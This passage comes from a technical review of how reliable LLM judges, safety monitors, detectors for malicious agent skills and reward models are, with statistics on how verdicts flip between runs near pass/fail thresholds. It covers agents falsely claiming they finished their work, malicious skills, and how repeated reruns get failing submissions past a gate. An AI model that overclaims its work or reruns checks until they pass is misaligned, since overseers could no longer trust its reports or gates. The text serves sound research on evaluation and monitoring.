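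| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.175 | 0.74 |
| 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

Ten repeats with one wording and one judge barely improve reliability, and no number of repeats could raise it above 0.625, because repeating a call does not reduce the wording and judge components. Using the same three wordings with each of three judges takes nine calls instead of ten and raises reliability to 0.82. Giving each judge its own three wordings would raise it slightly more, to 0.85, because the nine calls would then cover nine wordings instead of three.

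A repeat test on these data would give an intraclass correlation of 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, although the judge's single scores have a reliability of 0.56. The test uses one judge and one wording, so the judge's particular reactions to each transcript are the same on every run and count as signal.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers in language testing, works through a similar case with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English, using four prompt wordings, three models and five runs. For each pair of wording and model, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.91 to 0.94, but a single call had a reliability of only 0.74 once wordings and models counted as sources of error. Repeating the same call five times raised reliability to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Twelve calls, one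 for each pair of wording and model, gave 0.93, and running all of them five times added only 0.01. Kishore chose the size of each source of variation, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges.

These reliabilities apply to rankings, which do not change when a judge or a wording is uniformly strict. Strictness does matter at a gate with a fixed pass mark, so Kishore computes a second coefficient that also counts differences in strictness as error. For a single call, this coefficient is 0.67.

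### Perfect repeats, different scores

How severely a judge scores can depend on the wording of its instructions, even when its scores don't vary from run to run. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge that always gave a response the same score under the same wording. Each simulated study had 210 responses and three paraphrases of the instructions. Repeating the test with the same wording would have given a reliability of 1.00. But the variance between wordings was 0.177, compared with 0.996 between responses, and the reliability coefficient that counts differences in severity as error averaged 0.865.

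In this simulation, changing the wording moved every score by the same amount, so all three wordings ranked the responses identically. But a typical wording produced scores about 0.42 points above or below average, enough to change the verdict on responses near a pass mark. An overseer who tested only one wording could not detect this shift.

Real judges can also give identical scores when a small test is repeated. Zhu found this in a pilot where a judge scored 20 responses in two rounds.

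### What real pilots have found

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. One experiment used 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, each pairing a prompt with a response from one of four models. Three judges classified every response as safe or unsafe. Messing varied the wording and temperature, repeated the calls, and then split the variance of the benchmark's average score by source.

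| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges differing on particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to particular wordings | 12.4% |
| Wording, averaged over judges | Under 0.5% |
| Repeat runs | Under 0.5% |

Temperature also had a negligible effect. Wording mattered more than its own row suggests, because a wording that made one judge stricter did not necessarily make another stricter. The three rows that involve judges add up to 73 percent. Their share stayed between 68 and 83 percent when any one judge was left out, so a single odd judge did not cause the result.

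Messing then used the components to compare designs. Using three wordings and three judges would take nine calls per item instead of one and cut the standard error of the average by 49 percent. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 calls per item and reduce it by only another 5 percent.

Repeating a judgment matters more for a monitor that acts on one transcript at a time than for a researcher who reports an average for a whole benchmark. An average over 141 items already smooths out most run-to-run variation, since each call's error is independent of the others. Messing notes that this variation is large for individual items, and in Yagubyan's test it made up 45 percent of the variance in single scores.

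The effect of averaging can be calculated from the data in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), in which five models each answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench and scored all five models' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, differences in the judges' average severity made up about 26 percent of the variance of a single score. Averaging one judge's scores over the 80 questions shrinks the other components but not this one, which then makes up about 97 percent of the variance of the average.

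A judge that favors one system distorts comparisons between systems, and adding questions does not reduce the distortion. Harshness applied equally to every system would cancel out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) identifies this system-by-judge component, which shrinks only as judges are added, as the limit on how precisely a judged benchmark can measure a system. On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, acting as a judge, rated itself tied for first, although it came last in the average of the five judges.

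Ignoring these sources also produces misleading confidence intervals. Messing drew samples from 4,676 comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Nominal 95 percent intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time. The additional data narrowed the intervals, but they were still centred on one judge's results under one wording.

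Averaging also brought verdicts closer to people's preferences, as measured by human votes in the same data. When judges scored answers separately, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the voters from 67.0 to 72.5 percent. When judges chose between the two answers directly, the gain was smaller, from 68.3 to 69.6 percent.

### Spreading judges over answers

Running every judge on every item takes many calls. Zhu and colleagues propose a rotation in which each judge scores an equal share of the answers. Strict and lenient judges balance out over a full rotation, and every call can go to a new answer. They compared four ways to allocate five judge calls per MT-Bench question, counting how often the top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first using all the judges and answers.

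| Use of five calls per question | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Five judges take one answer each, in rotation | 20% |

Rotating judges across a model's answers did better than having all five judges score one answer because it also averaged over the variation in the model's answers. This works when testing a model, which can answer the same question again. A monitor has only one transcript of what an agent did, so it cannot spread its judges over several answers. Rotating judges across transcripts would make each verdict depend on which judge scored the transcript.

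### Regression models of the judges

A large judge component shows that some judges are stricter than others, but not which ones. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate such effects directly with a regression. They assume that each score reflects a position $\phi$ on a continuous hidden scale, which is a sum of separate effects:

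$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}}, \qquad P(\text{score} > k) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{c_k-\phi}}$

The first term is the overall average, the second is the grader's leniency, and the third is the quality of the model that wrote the answer. The cutpoints $c_k$ divide the hidden scale into the scores that graders can give. The regression estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

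Suppose the cutpoint between pass and fail is 0, and an average judge places the log-file transcript at −0.4 and so passes it 40 percent of the time. A judge with a leniency of 1.25 places it at 0.85 and passes it 70 percent of the time. For a transcript at 5, the same leniency raises the pass rate only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent. Subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient judge's pass rate would therefore be wrong for most transcripts.

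This Bayesian approach starts with a range of plausible values for each effect, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it to a posterior distribution. If the central 95 percent of the posterior for a judge's leniency lies above zero, there is strong evidence that the judge is lenient. A hierarchical version groups the judges, for example as human or automated graders, and pulls the estimate for a judge with few scores toward its group's average.

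An analyst can add terms for other suspected biases. A term for each pair of grader and model can show whether a judge favours answers from its own model family, and a term for length can show whether it rewards longer answers more than people do. Kishore built a length bias into the simulated scores. The reliability coefficients did not reveal it, and agreement with human raters looked good. The bias appeared only in a regression of the difference between model and human scores on length, where the difference rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in length.

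Regression can also separate two causes of low agreement. In one simulated example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between graders was below zero. Removing each grader's estimated leniency from the regression's predictions raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. Adjusting the scores for those differences would have helped, but repeating the grading would not. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover known effects, not how large those effects are in practice. The regression also detects only the biases that the analyst includes a term for.

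### Limits of the estimates

Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in severity between models was 0.077, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper end is more than twice the total of all the estimated components. The item-by-judge component had a much narrower interval, from 0.126 to 0.191, because it was estimated from 120 responses. A pilot with three judges may therefore be good enough for planning a ranking but not for setting a pass mark that has to work with any judge. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten.

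Even then, the uncertainty in the components carries over to the projected reliability. In the simulation of the perfectly repeatable judge, the middle 90 percent of the studies gave coefficients from 0.667 to 0.988, although they all used the same judge. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) draws many plausible sets of components from a Bayesian model and computes the reliability for each, which gives an interval for the coefficient.

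The wordings being compared also have to ask for the same thing. Messing applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, and found that question wording explained 2.7 percent of the variance. Messing had excluded one wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent.

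The average of three judges' scores measures the panel's view rather than any one judge's. If the overseer will always use the same three judges and makes no claim about others, their particular reactions to each item no longer count as error. In the invented example, this raises the reliability of the nine-call design from 0.82 to 0.93, though the scores stay the same. Both figures are valid, but the higher one applies only to these three judges. Neither measures whether the panel is right, because a bias that all three judges share counts as signal.

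Like the intraclass correlation, this reliability depends on how much the items differ. Choi and colleagues conclude that a model is unfit to judge if its reliability falls below 0.7. Zhu criticises this conclusion because the same judge would have a lower reliability if the test responses covered a narrower range. Reporting the components themselves avoids this problem.

Variance components estimated on one task may not apply to another. Zhu and colleagues tested five judges on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, and four of them ranked the models identically, but the same judges had disagreed about first place on MT-Bench. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, found differences even within one exam. Seven AI raters, all older models by 2026, scored 120 pieces of writing by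 30 learners of Chinese. With two raters and two exercises of each type, the reliability was 0.65 for stories and 0.51 for emails.

Whether emails or stories had the higher reliability also depended on what the researchers wanted to measure. With one AI rater and one exercise, reliability was 0.65 for emails and 0.54 for stories if they wanted to know only how well students did on that exercise. When they counted the choice of exercise as a source of error, reliability fell to 0.29 for emails and 0.39 for stories. Students' relative performance varied more between email exercises than between story exercises, so a consistent score on one email was a poor guide to how they would do on the next.

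## What inconsistency does to monitors and pass/fail decisions

Reliability coefficients describe scores, but monitors and release gates turn scores into decisions about whether to flag a transcript or release a model. Most run-to-run variation in a score does not affect these decisions, but even a small change can reverse one when the score is near the threshold. If the pass mark is 6, a change from 5.9 to 6.1 turns a fail into a pass, just as a change from 1 to 10 would.

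### Near the threshold

Suppose a judge's scores for a transcript follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the log-file example. The chance of a reversal depends on how far the transcript's average score lies from the pass mark.

| Distance from the pass mark | Runs with the less common decision | Chance that two runs reach opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
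| 0.2 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The number of reversals in a whole workload depends on how many transcripts score near the pass mark. If each point of the scale near the pass mark contains a share $g$ of all transcripts, the decisions from two runs differ on a share of about $1.13\,g\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. For the same judge, that is 2.3 percent of the workload when each point contains 5 percent of transcripts, and 9 percent when each contains 20 percent. A monitor's self-agreement can therefore change when the overseer moves the threshold or gives the monitor different transcripts.

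Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) observed in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that reversals cluster near the threshold. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev made 819 decisions about whether students' chemistry answers met particular criteria, with a threshold of 0.5. Over five passes, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3 percent of these decisions. In each of those cases, its average probability lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

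The probabilities were much less repeatable than the verdicts. Depending on how the researchers framed the question, only 4 to 36 percent of the decisions got the same probability all five times, but most of the changes were too small or too far from 0.5 to change the verdict. An overseer whose judge reports probabilities can therefore see after one pass which verdicts might change. Most language-model judges return only a verdict and an explanation. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 decisions when Rao and Callison-Burch asked it twice. Most of those decisions had three to five possible ratings, so the figure is not comparable with Jev's.

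*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models that choose the safer of two answers, reports that some votes change between runs even at temperature zero. It suggests that the model may judge the two answers about equally safe. As with Brocai and Becker's close pairs, that explanation is less reassuring for a pass/fail decision than for a ranking.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that verdicts reversed between identical runs of aisev, an open-source tool for government safety testing from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool uses a language model as a grader, but its code did not set the grader's temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 runs, disagreement on individual items near the pass/fail boundary reached about 50 percent, roughly the maximum possible with two verdicts.

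Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. One or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts, even when Tamba restricted the grader to the most likely token at each step. A pass on such an item can therefore be luck, which matters if a developer decides whether to deploy a model based on one run. Because these items were borderline, the results do not show how often verdicts change over a full evaluation. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report the grader's inconsistency alongside the scores.

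### Steady totals, changing decisions

A judge's overall accuracy can hide these reversals because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. Suppose a judge is always right on 850 items, always wrong on 50, and right half the time on 100 near ties. Two runs will reach opposite decisions on about 50 items, but accuracy will stay close to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

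Jev's results fit this account. About 24 of its 819 chemistry decisions changed at least once, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.36 percentage points, or about three decisions. Tossing a coin for each of those 24 decisions would have produced a similar standard deviation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. The same model won overall every time, although the judge's verdict changed on ten of the prompts.

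The strongest evidence comes from security screening. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a particular task. Some skills on public hubs contain malicious instructions, for example to steal passwords. Hubs therefore run automated detectors and may warn users about a skill or restrict its distribution. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use language models, running each one three times on seven sets of skills. The paper measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malicious skills a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows the results for the two sets that came from public hubs.

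| Detector | MalWild: F1 (standard deviation) | MalWild: skills with a changed verdict | MalSkillBench-Wild: F1 (standard deviation) | MalSkillBench-Wild: skills with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 0.899 (0.010) | 16% | 0.974 (0.003) | 2% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 (0.020) | 33% | 0.967 (0.004) | 10% |
| skillspector | 0.654 (0.027) | 57% | 0.617 (0.016) | 42% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 (0.061) | 64% | 0.891 (0.011) | 32% |

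Three tosses of a fair coin fail to match 75 percent of the time, so AI-Infra-Guard's 64 percent on MalWild is very high. But MalWild is unusually hard. Its 34 harmless skills contain many suspicious-looking patterns, and all were labeled "malicious" until Yang and colleagues reviewed them. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 also varied noticeably on this set. MalSkillBench-Wild is a better example of a steady overall score, because the detector's F1 hardly moved there even though almost a third of its verdicts changed.

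The way each detector reaches a decision probably explains part of the difference. AI-Infra-Guard starts with a safety score of 100 and subtracts points for each problem it finds. Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a block. One problem rated "high" or two rated "medium" are enough to lower the score to 60. If the model rates a single problem "medium" on one run and "high" on the next, the decision can change from approve to block.

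skill-scanner also blocks a skill for one "high" rating, but it combines the model's findings with those of fixed rules. The model can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove what the rules found. A skill that the rules alone would block therefore stays blocked on every run. In skillspector, the model can discard the rules' findings, and it keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The detector then adds up the severity of the remaining findings and compares the total with another threshold, so a small change can alter the outcome at either stage.

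The thresholds also caused many of the misses in the main experiment. In 119 of skill-scanner's 200 misses, the detector had found the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these, but it would also block more harmless skills, because the same types of finding are common in malicious and harmless skills.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test closer to agent monitoring. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts in which an agent had not covered all the files it was supposed to, and decided whether the agent admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. It judged each of 774 transcripts eight times. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1 percent of the transcripts, and resampling the verdicts changed each of the study's main rates by less than one percentage point.

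The flip rate averaged 2.3 percent overall, but all the flips were in 69 transcripts, where the rate averaged about 26 percent. Someone deciding what to do about one agent should not rely on a single verdict, because that agent's transcript might be one of the 69.

A pass/fail decision based on an average is more consistent than one based on a single item, unless the average is close to the threshold. For example, if a model's measured pass rate averages 90.2 percent across evaluations, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the model will miss a 90 percent requirement in about a third of them.

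### Varying behaviour and a varying grader

When developers repeat an evaluation, the tested model usually writes new answers, so a result can change because the model behaved differently or because the grader did. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response once, as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model.

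These percentages mix both kinds of variation. To isolate the judge's variation, Larsen looked at requests for which a model at temperature zero wrote identical responses with all five seeds. Any difference in their labels had to come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with five identical responses | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, requests with different labels | 1 | 9 |
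| All requests with different labels at temperature zero | About 45 of 876 | 81 of 876 |

At least 9 of Qwen's 81 changes therefore came from the judge alone, and the true number could be much higher. The judge's labels varied on 5.8 percent of the 154 requests. At that rate, about 51 of all 876 requests would have had different labels even if Qwen had answered identically every time. This estimate is rough because requests that always get the same response may be unlike the others. The same judge's labels for Llama's responses almost never varied, so a noise rate measured on one model's responses may not apply to another's.

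At a temperature of 1, labels varied across the five seeds on about 23 percent of requests for both Llama and Qwen. The judge's settings had not changed, so most of the increase probably came from the models' behaviour. Some of it could have come from the judge if the responses at higher temperatures were harder to label.

The choice of judge and labels also affected the measured instability. When Llama 3.1 70B labelled the Llama 8B responses, 32 percent of requests had a changed label, compared with 27 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled them. With three labels, the average across the four models was 25 percent. The average fell to 18 percent when partial compliance was counted as compliance, and to 11 percent when it was counted as refusal.

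Variation between grades of the same response and variation between responses call for different treatment. Averaging several grades of one response reduces random grading error. But a majority vote over several responses can hide dangerous behaviour, because a model that complies with a harmful request one time in five counts as refusing it. Larsen uses the majority label as the reference for deciding how many responses to collect, and finds that a single response from Llama 8B matches it 92.5 percent of the time.

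For safety, the rate of compliance is often more useful than the majority label. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one compliant response, and the median number of attempts needed to get one was only two.

An evaluator can tell whether variation comes from the responses or the grader by collecting several responses to each request and grading each response several times. If two grades of the same response disagree as often as grades of different responses to the same request, the variation comes from the grader. An overseer using a monitor can repeat the monitor's verdict but can't collect new responses to compare.

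### Flagging on either of two runs

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts show serious misbehaviour. Real problems can be about this rare. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. Monitor A has a 70 percent chance of flagging each bad transcript on every run, so it catches about 70 per run. Monitor B also catches 70, but it flags the same ones every time and never the other 30.

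The overseer now runs each monitor twice and investigates a transcript if either run flags it. Monitor A misses a bad transcript only if both runs miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. It therefore catches 91 on average, while Monitor B still catches 70.

Each monitor also flags a random 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless transcripts on every run, which produces 999 false alarms. With two runs, the chance that a harmless transcript is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, so the number of harmless transcripts flagged nearly doubles to 1,988.

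| Rule for investigating a transcript | Bad transcripts caught by A | Bad transcripts caught by B | False alarms from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 70 | 70 | 999 |
| Either of two runs flags it | 91 | 70 | 1,988 |
| Any of three runs flags it | 97 | 70 | 2,967 |
| Any of five runs flags it | 99.8 | 70 | 4,896 |
| Both of two runs flag it | 49 | 70 | 10 |

With Monitor B, flagging a transcript when either run flags it gives reviewers almost 1,000 more false alarms and catches no additional bad transcripts. Requiring both runs to flag a transcript works much better for this monitor because it still catches 70 bad transcripts and produces only about 10 false alarms. The same rule would make Monitor A miss more than half of the bad transcripts.

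These figures assume that false alarms are random. If a monitor always flags the same 999 harmless transcripts, both rules leave 999 false alarms. Yang and colleagues found many false alarms with causes that could recur on every run. The most common cause was access to credentials or local data for ordinary purposes. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

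Overall self-agreement does not reveal which monitor the overseer has. Two runs reach the same decision on 97.98 percent of transcripts for Monitor A and 98.02 percent for Monitor B, because nearly all the disagreements are false alarms. To tell the monitors apart, the overseer has to repeat them on transcripts already known to be bad. The benefit of a second run then follows from a simple formula:

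$\text{caught by either run} = \text{average caught by one run} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{number on which the runs differ})$

Two runs of Monitor A differ on 42 bad transcripts on average, which gives 70 + 42/2 = 91. Two runs of Monitor B never differ on a bad transcript, so the second run adds nothing. The same formula gives the number of false alarms when applied to harmless transcripts.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes, as one did in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026). ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking screened the titles and abstracts of 1,131 papers twice, with the same instructions, to decide which ones the researchers should read in full for a review of research on human gaze. Papers that it marked "unclear" stayed in, because a wrong exclusion would permanently remove a relevant study.

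The two runs agreed on 91.7 percent of the 1,131 papers and disagreed on the other 94. One run kept 493 papers and the other kept 509, and their overall performance was nearly identical. After full reading, 316 of the papers were found eligible.

| Eligible papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept by both runs | 247 |
| Kept only by the first run | 14 |
| Kept only by the second run | 15 |
| Missed by both runs | 40 |

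The runs found 261 and 262 eligible papers, but whether 29 of the eligible papers were found depended on which run the researchers used. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have found 276. Compared with using the first run alone, the researchers would have had to read 55 more papers, 15 of them eligible. If each eligible paper had had the same independent chance of being found in each run, as with Monitor A, the two runs together would have found about 307 and missed only nine. The runs missed mostly the same papers, so the second run added about a third as many eligible papers as it would have if the errors had been independent.

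Two human screenings complemented each other much better than the two ChatGPT runs did. A lead reviewer found 262 of the eligible papers and a team of four assistants found 260, but together they found 310. They would have had to read 647 papers in full, compared with 548 for the ChatGPT runs.

The comparison probably makes the human screeners look somewhat better than they were. The researchers read a paper in full only if at least one of the four screenings, two by people and two by models, had kept it. An eligible paper that both the reviewer and the assistants missed was therefore counted only if a model had kept it. Any eligible papers that all four screenings missed are absent from the table, so the two ChatGPT runs may have missed more than 40.

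No AI laboratory appears to have published how often the monitor it uses on its own agents gives the same judgment when rerun on the same input. OpenAI has, however, released figures on the scale of its monitoring. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alert from real use reached the highest severity.

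If these are the monitor's raw alerts, random false alarms at the moderate level occurred in at most about one in 10,000 sessions. The figures provide little evidence about misses. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Rerunning the monitor on those sessions several times would show whether it catches them reliably, like the 70 that Monitor B always flags, or only on some runs.

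### Requiring every criterion at once

Some gates pass a submission only if it meets every criterion on a list. Suppose a submission meets all 20 criteria, and the judge recognizes this correctly 98 percent of the time for each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the submission passes is

$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$

so the gate wrongly fails it a third of the time. The table shows how quickly the problem grows.

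| Number of criteria | Chance that a fully compliant submission passes | Chance that two runs reach the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 70% |
| 20 | 67% | 56% |
| 50 | 36% | 54% |

Two runs agree almost as often with 50 criteria as with 20, because they more often both fail a submission and less often both pass it. Both runs fail a compliant submission about 11 percent of the time with 20 criteria and about 40 percent with 50. The judge's consistency on single criteria can therefore be a poor predictor of how consistent the overall pass/fail decision is. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* showed this with real submissions.

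In the 20-criterion example, small random errors become a systematic bias towards failure. A submission that misses exactly one criterion passes only if the judge errs on that criterion and on none of the others, which happens about 1.4 percent of the time with a 2 percent error rate. The gate therefore wrongly fails far more submissions than it wrongly passes. That may be acceptable when a wrong pass would be dangerous, but designers should choose this strictness deliberately, not introduce it by accident when they add criteria.

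The calculation assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over submissions and criteria. If most submissions are clear on every criterion and a few have several borderline ones, most compliant submissions will pass every time. The average error rate per criterion would be the same in both cases, so the overseer also has to measure how repeatable the final decision is.

A rule that requires several flags before it acts can protect a system from random errors. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If its classifier wrongly blocked a random 1 percent of harmless actions, three blocks in a row would occur in about one in 2,000 sessions of 500 harmless actions, and twenty blocks in total in fewer than one in a million. The rule does not protect against systematic errors. If the classifier always blocked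 a particular harmless action and the agent kept trying it, the third attempt would trigger manual approval.

### Accepting any passing rerun

People often repeat a failed check when they suspect the failure was a fluke. If they accept the first pass, a submission needs to pass only one of several runs. Suppose a submission deserves to fail, but the judge passes it on 20 percent of runs. Each repeat then gives it another 20 percent chance of passing.

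| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Reruns do the most damage in borderline cases, where a failure is easiest to dismiss as bad luck. They are much less likely to get a clear failure through. If the judge passes a submission on one run in 1,000, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to only about 1 percent.

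The suspicion may also be correct. The 20-criterion gate wrongly fails a fully compliant submission a third of the time, and allowing three attempts would let 96 percent of such submissions pass. But if a submission misses one criterion and the judge overlooks this on 20 percent of runs, allowing three attempts would also raise its chance of passing from 14 percent to 36 percent.

Rerunning only the failures raises the pass rate, even if every rerun is done honestly and with the same settings. It is fairer to choose the number of runs before seeing any results and to count every run.

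Testing many versions of a system has the same effect without any reruns. If 20 versions should all fail but each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The record of a pass should therefore include how many attempts and how many versions came before it.

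## What inconsistency does to reward models and training

A training run uses many thousands of verdicts, whereas a gate uses a verdict to make one decision. Each batch of verdicts slightly changes the model that the judge scores next. Random errors partly cancel, because some responses get too much reward and others too little, but systematic errors push the model in the same direction every time.

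### Trained scorers and prompted judges

Developers usually build a trained scorer by taking a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and training it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The scorer does not sample, so it gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding. A prompted judge's reward is a random draw, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) notes that a single query may be enough for some items while others need many.

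A repeatable score can still depend on wording. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model using a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of an argument. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. Retraining a scorer can also change its scores. Two scorers trained on different samples of the same labels will disagree about some close pairs, and running one scorer repeatedly won't show which pairs those are.

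Developers can make a prompted judge repeatable by storing its scores and reusing them. *Learning to Present* (2026) does this when training a model to make slides, so identical outputs always get identical rewards. Reusing a score also preserves any error in it, as fixing the random seed would.

### How noise enters the training step

Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. One step works like this:

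1. The model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each response.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. It makes responses with positive results more likely and responses with negative results less likely, in proportion to their size.

The number that comes out of the fourth step is the response's advantage:

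$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s_r$ is its standard deviation. The *Olmo 3* recipe leaves out the division by $s_r$.

Suppose four responses deserve 7.0, 6.5, 6.0 and 5.5, and the judge makes random errors of −0.6, +0.6, +0.2 and 0.

| Deserved score | Advantage without noise | Judge's score | Advantage with noise |
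|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1.34 | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| 6.5 | 0.45 | 7.1 | 1.40 |
| 6.0 | −0.45 | 6.2 | −0.18 |
| 5.5 | −1.34 | 5.5 | −1.40 |

The best response gets almost no encouragement, and the second-best gets most of it.

The division can also magnify small errors. If four responses are equally good and the judge gives them 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 6.9, their advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. These advantages are as large as those in the table, even though the scores differ by at most 0.2 points and the differences are all noise.

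If the scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for a reward that combines a judge's score with whether a solution works when a program runs it. If the judge gives every response in the group the same score, the combined reward ranks the responses only by their chance of working.

### How much of an advantage is noise

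Before the division, a response's advantage is its true gap from the group average plus its own scoring error minus the group's average error. Nothing in the method filters that error out. The reliability of the scores within a group is therefore the same ratio as the intraclass correlation:

$\text{reliability} = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$

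With equal variances, reliability is 0.5. Averaging four independent judgments of each response raises it to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

The quality variance in this formula is the variance among responses to one prompt, which is usually much smaller than the variance across a whole workload. Yagubyan's judge, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, would have a reliability of only 0.5 within a group of responses whose quality also had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A judge that looks reliable in an evaluation can therefore provide poor rewards for training.

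Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign, so that training discourages a response it should encourage or the reverse. If the errors are independent and normal, the chance of the correct sign is

$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{d\,\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$

Here $d$ is the response's distance from the group average, in standard deviations of quality, $R$ is the quality variance divided by the noise variance, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives results for groups of eight.

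| Quality variance ÷ noise variance | Reliability | Correct sign, 1 standard deviation from average | Correct sign, 0.25 standard deviations from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 98% | 70% |

Training a model can lower a judge's reliability even if the judge doesn't change, because a model's responses to a prompt often become more alike as it improves. If the standard deviation of their quality halves and the judge's noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.5 falls to 0.2.

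### Screening a judge before training

Chen, Parker and colleagues (August 2026) describe a test for this problem in *Thomson*, a report on a family of models that Thomson Reuters built from open ones. They trained the models with a variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. Before using a judge as a reward, they had it score several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, and score every response several times.

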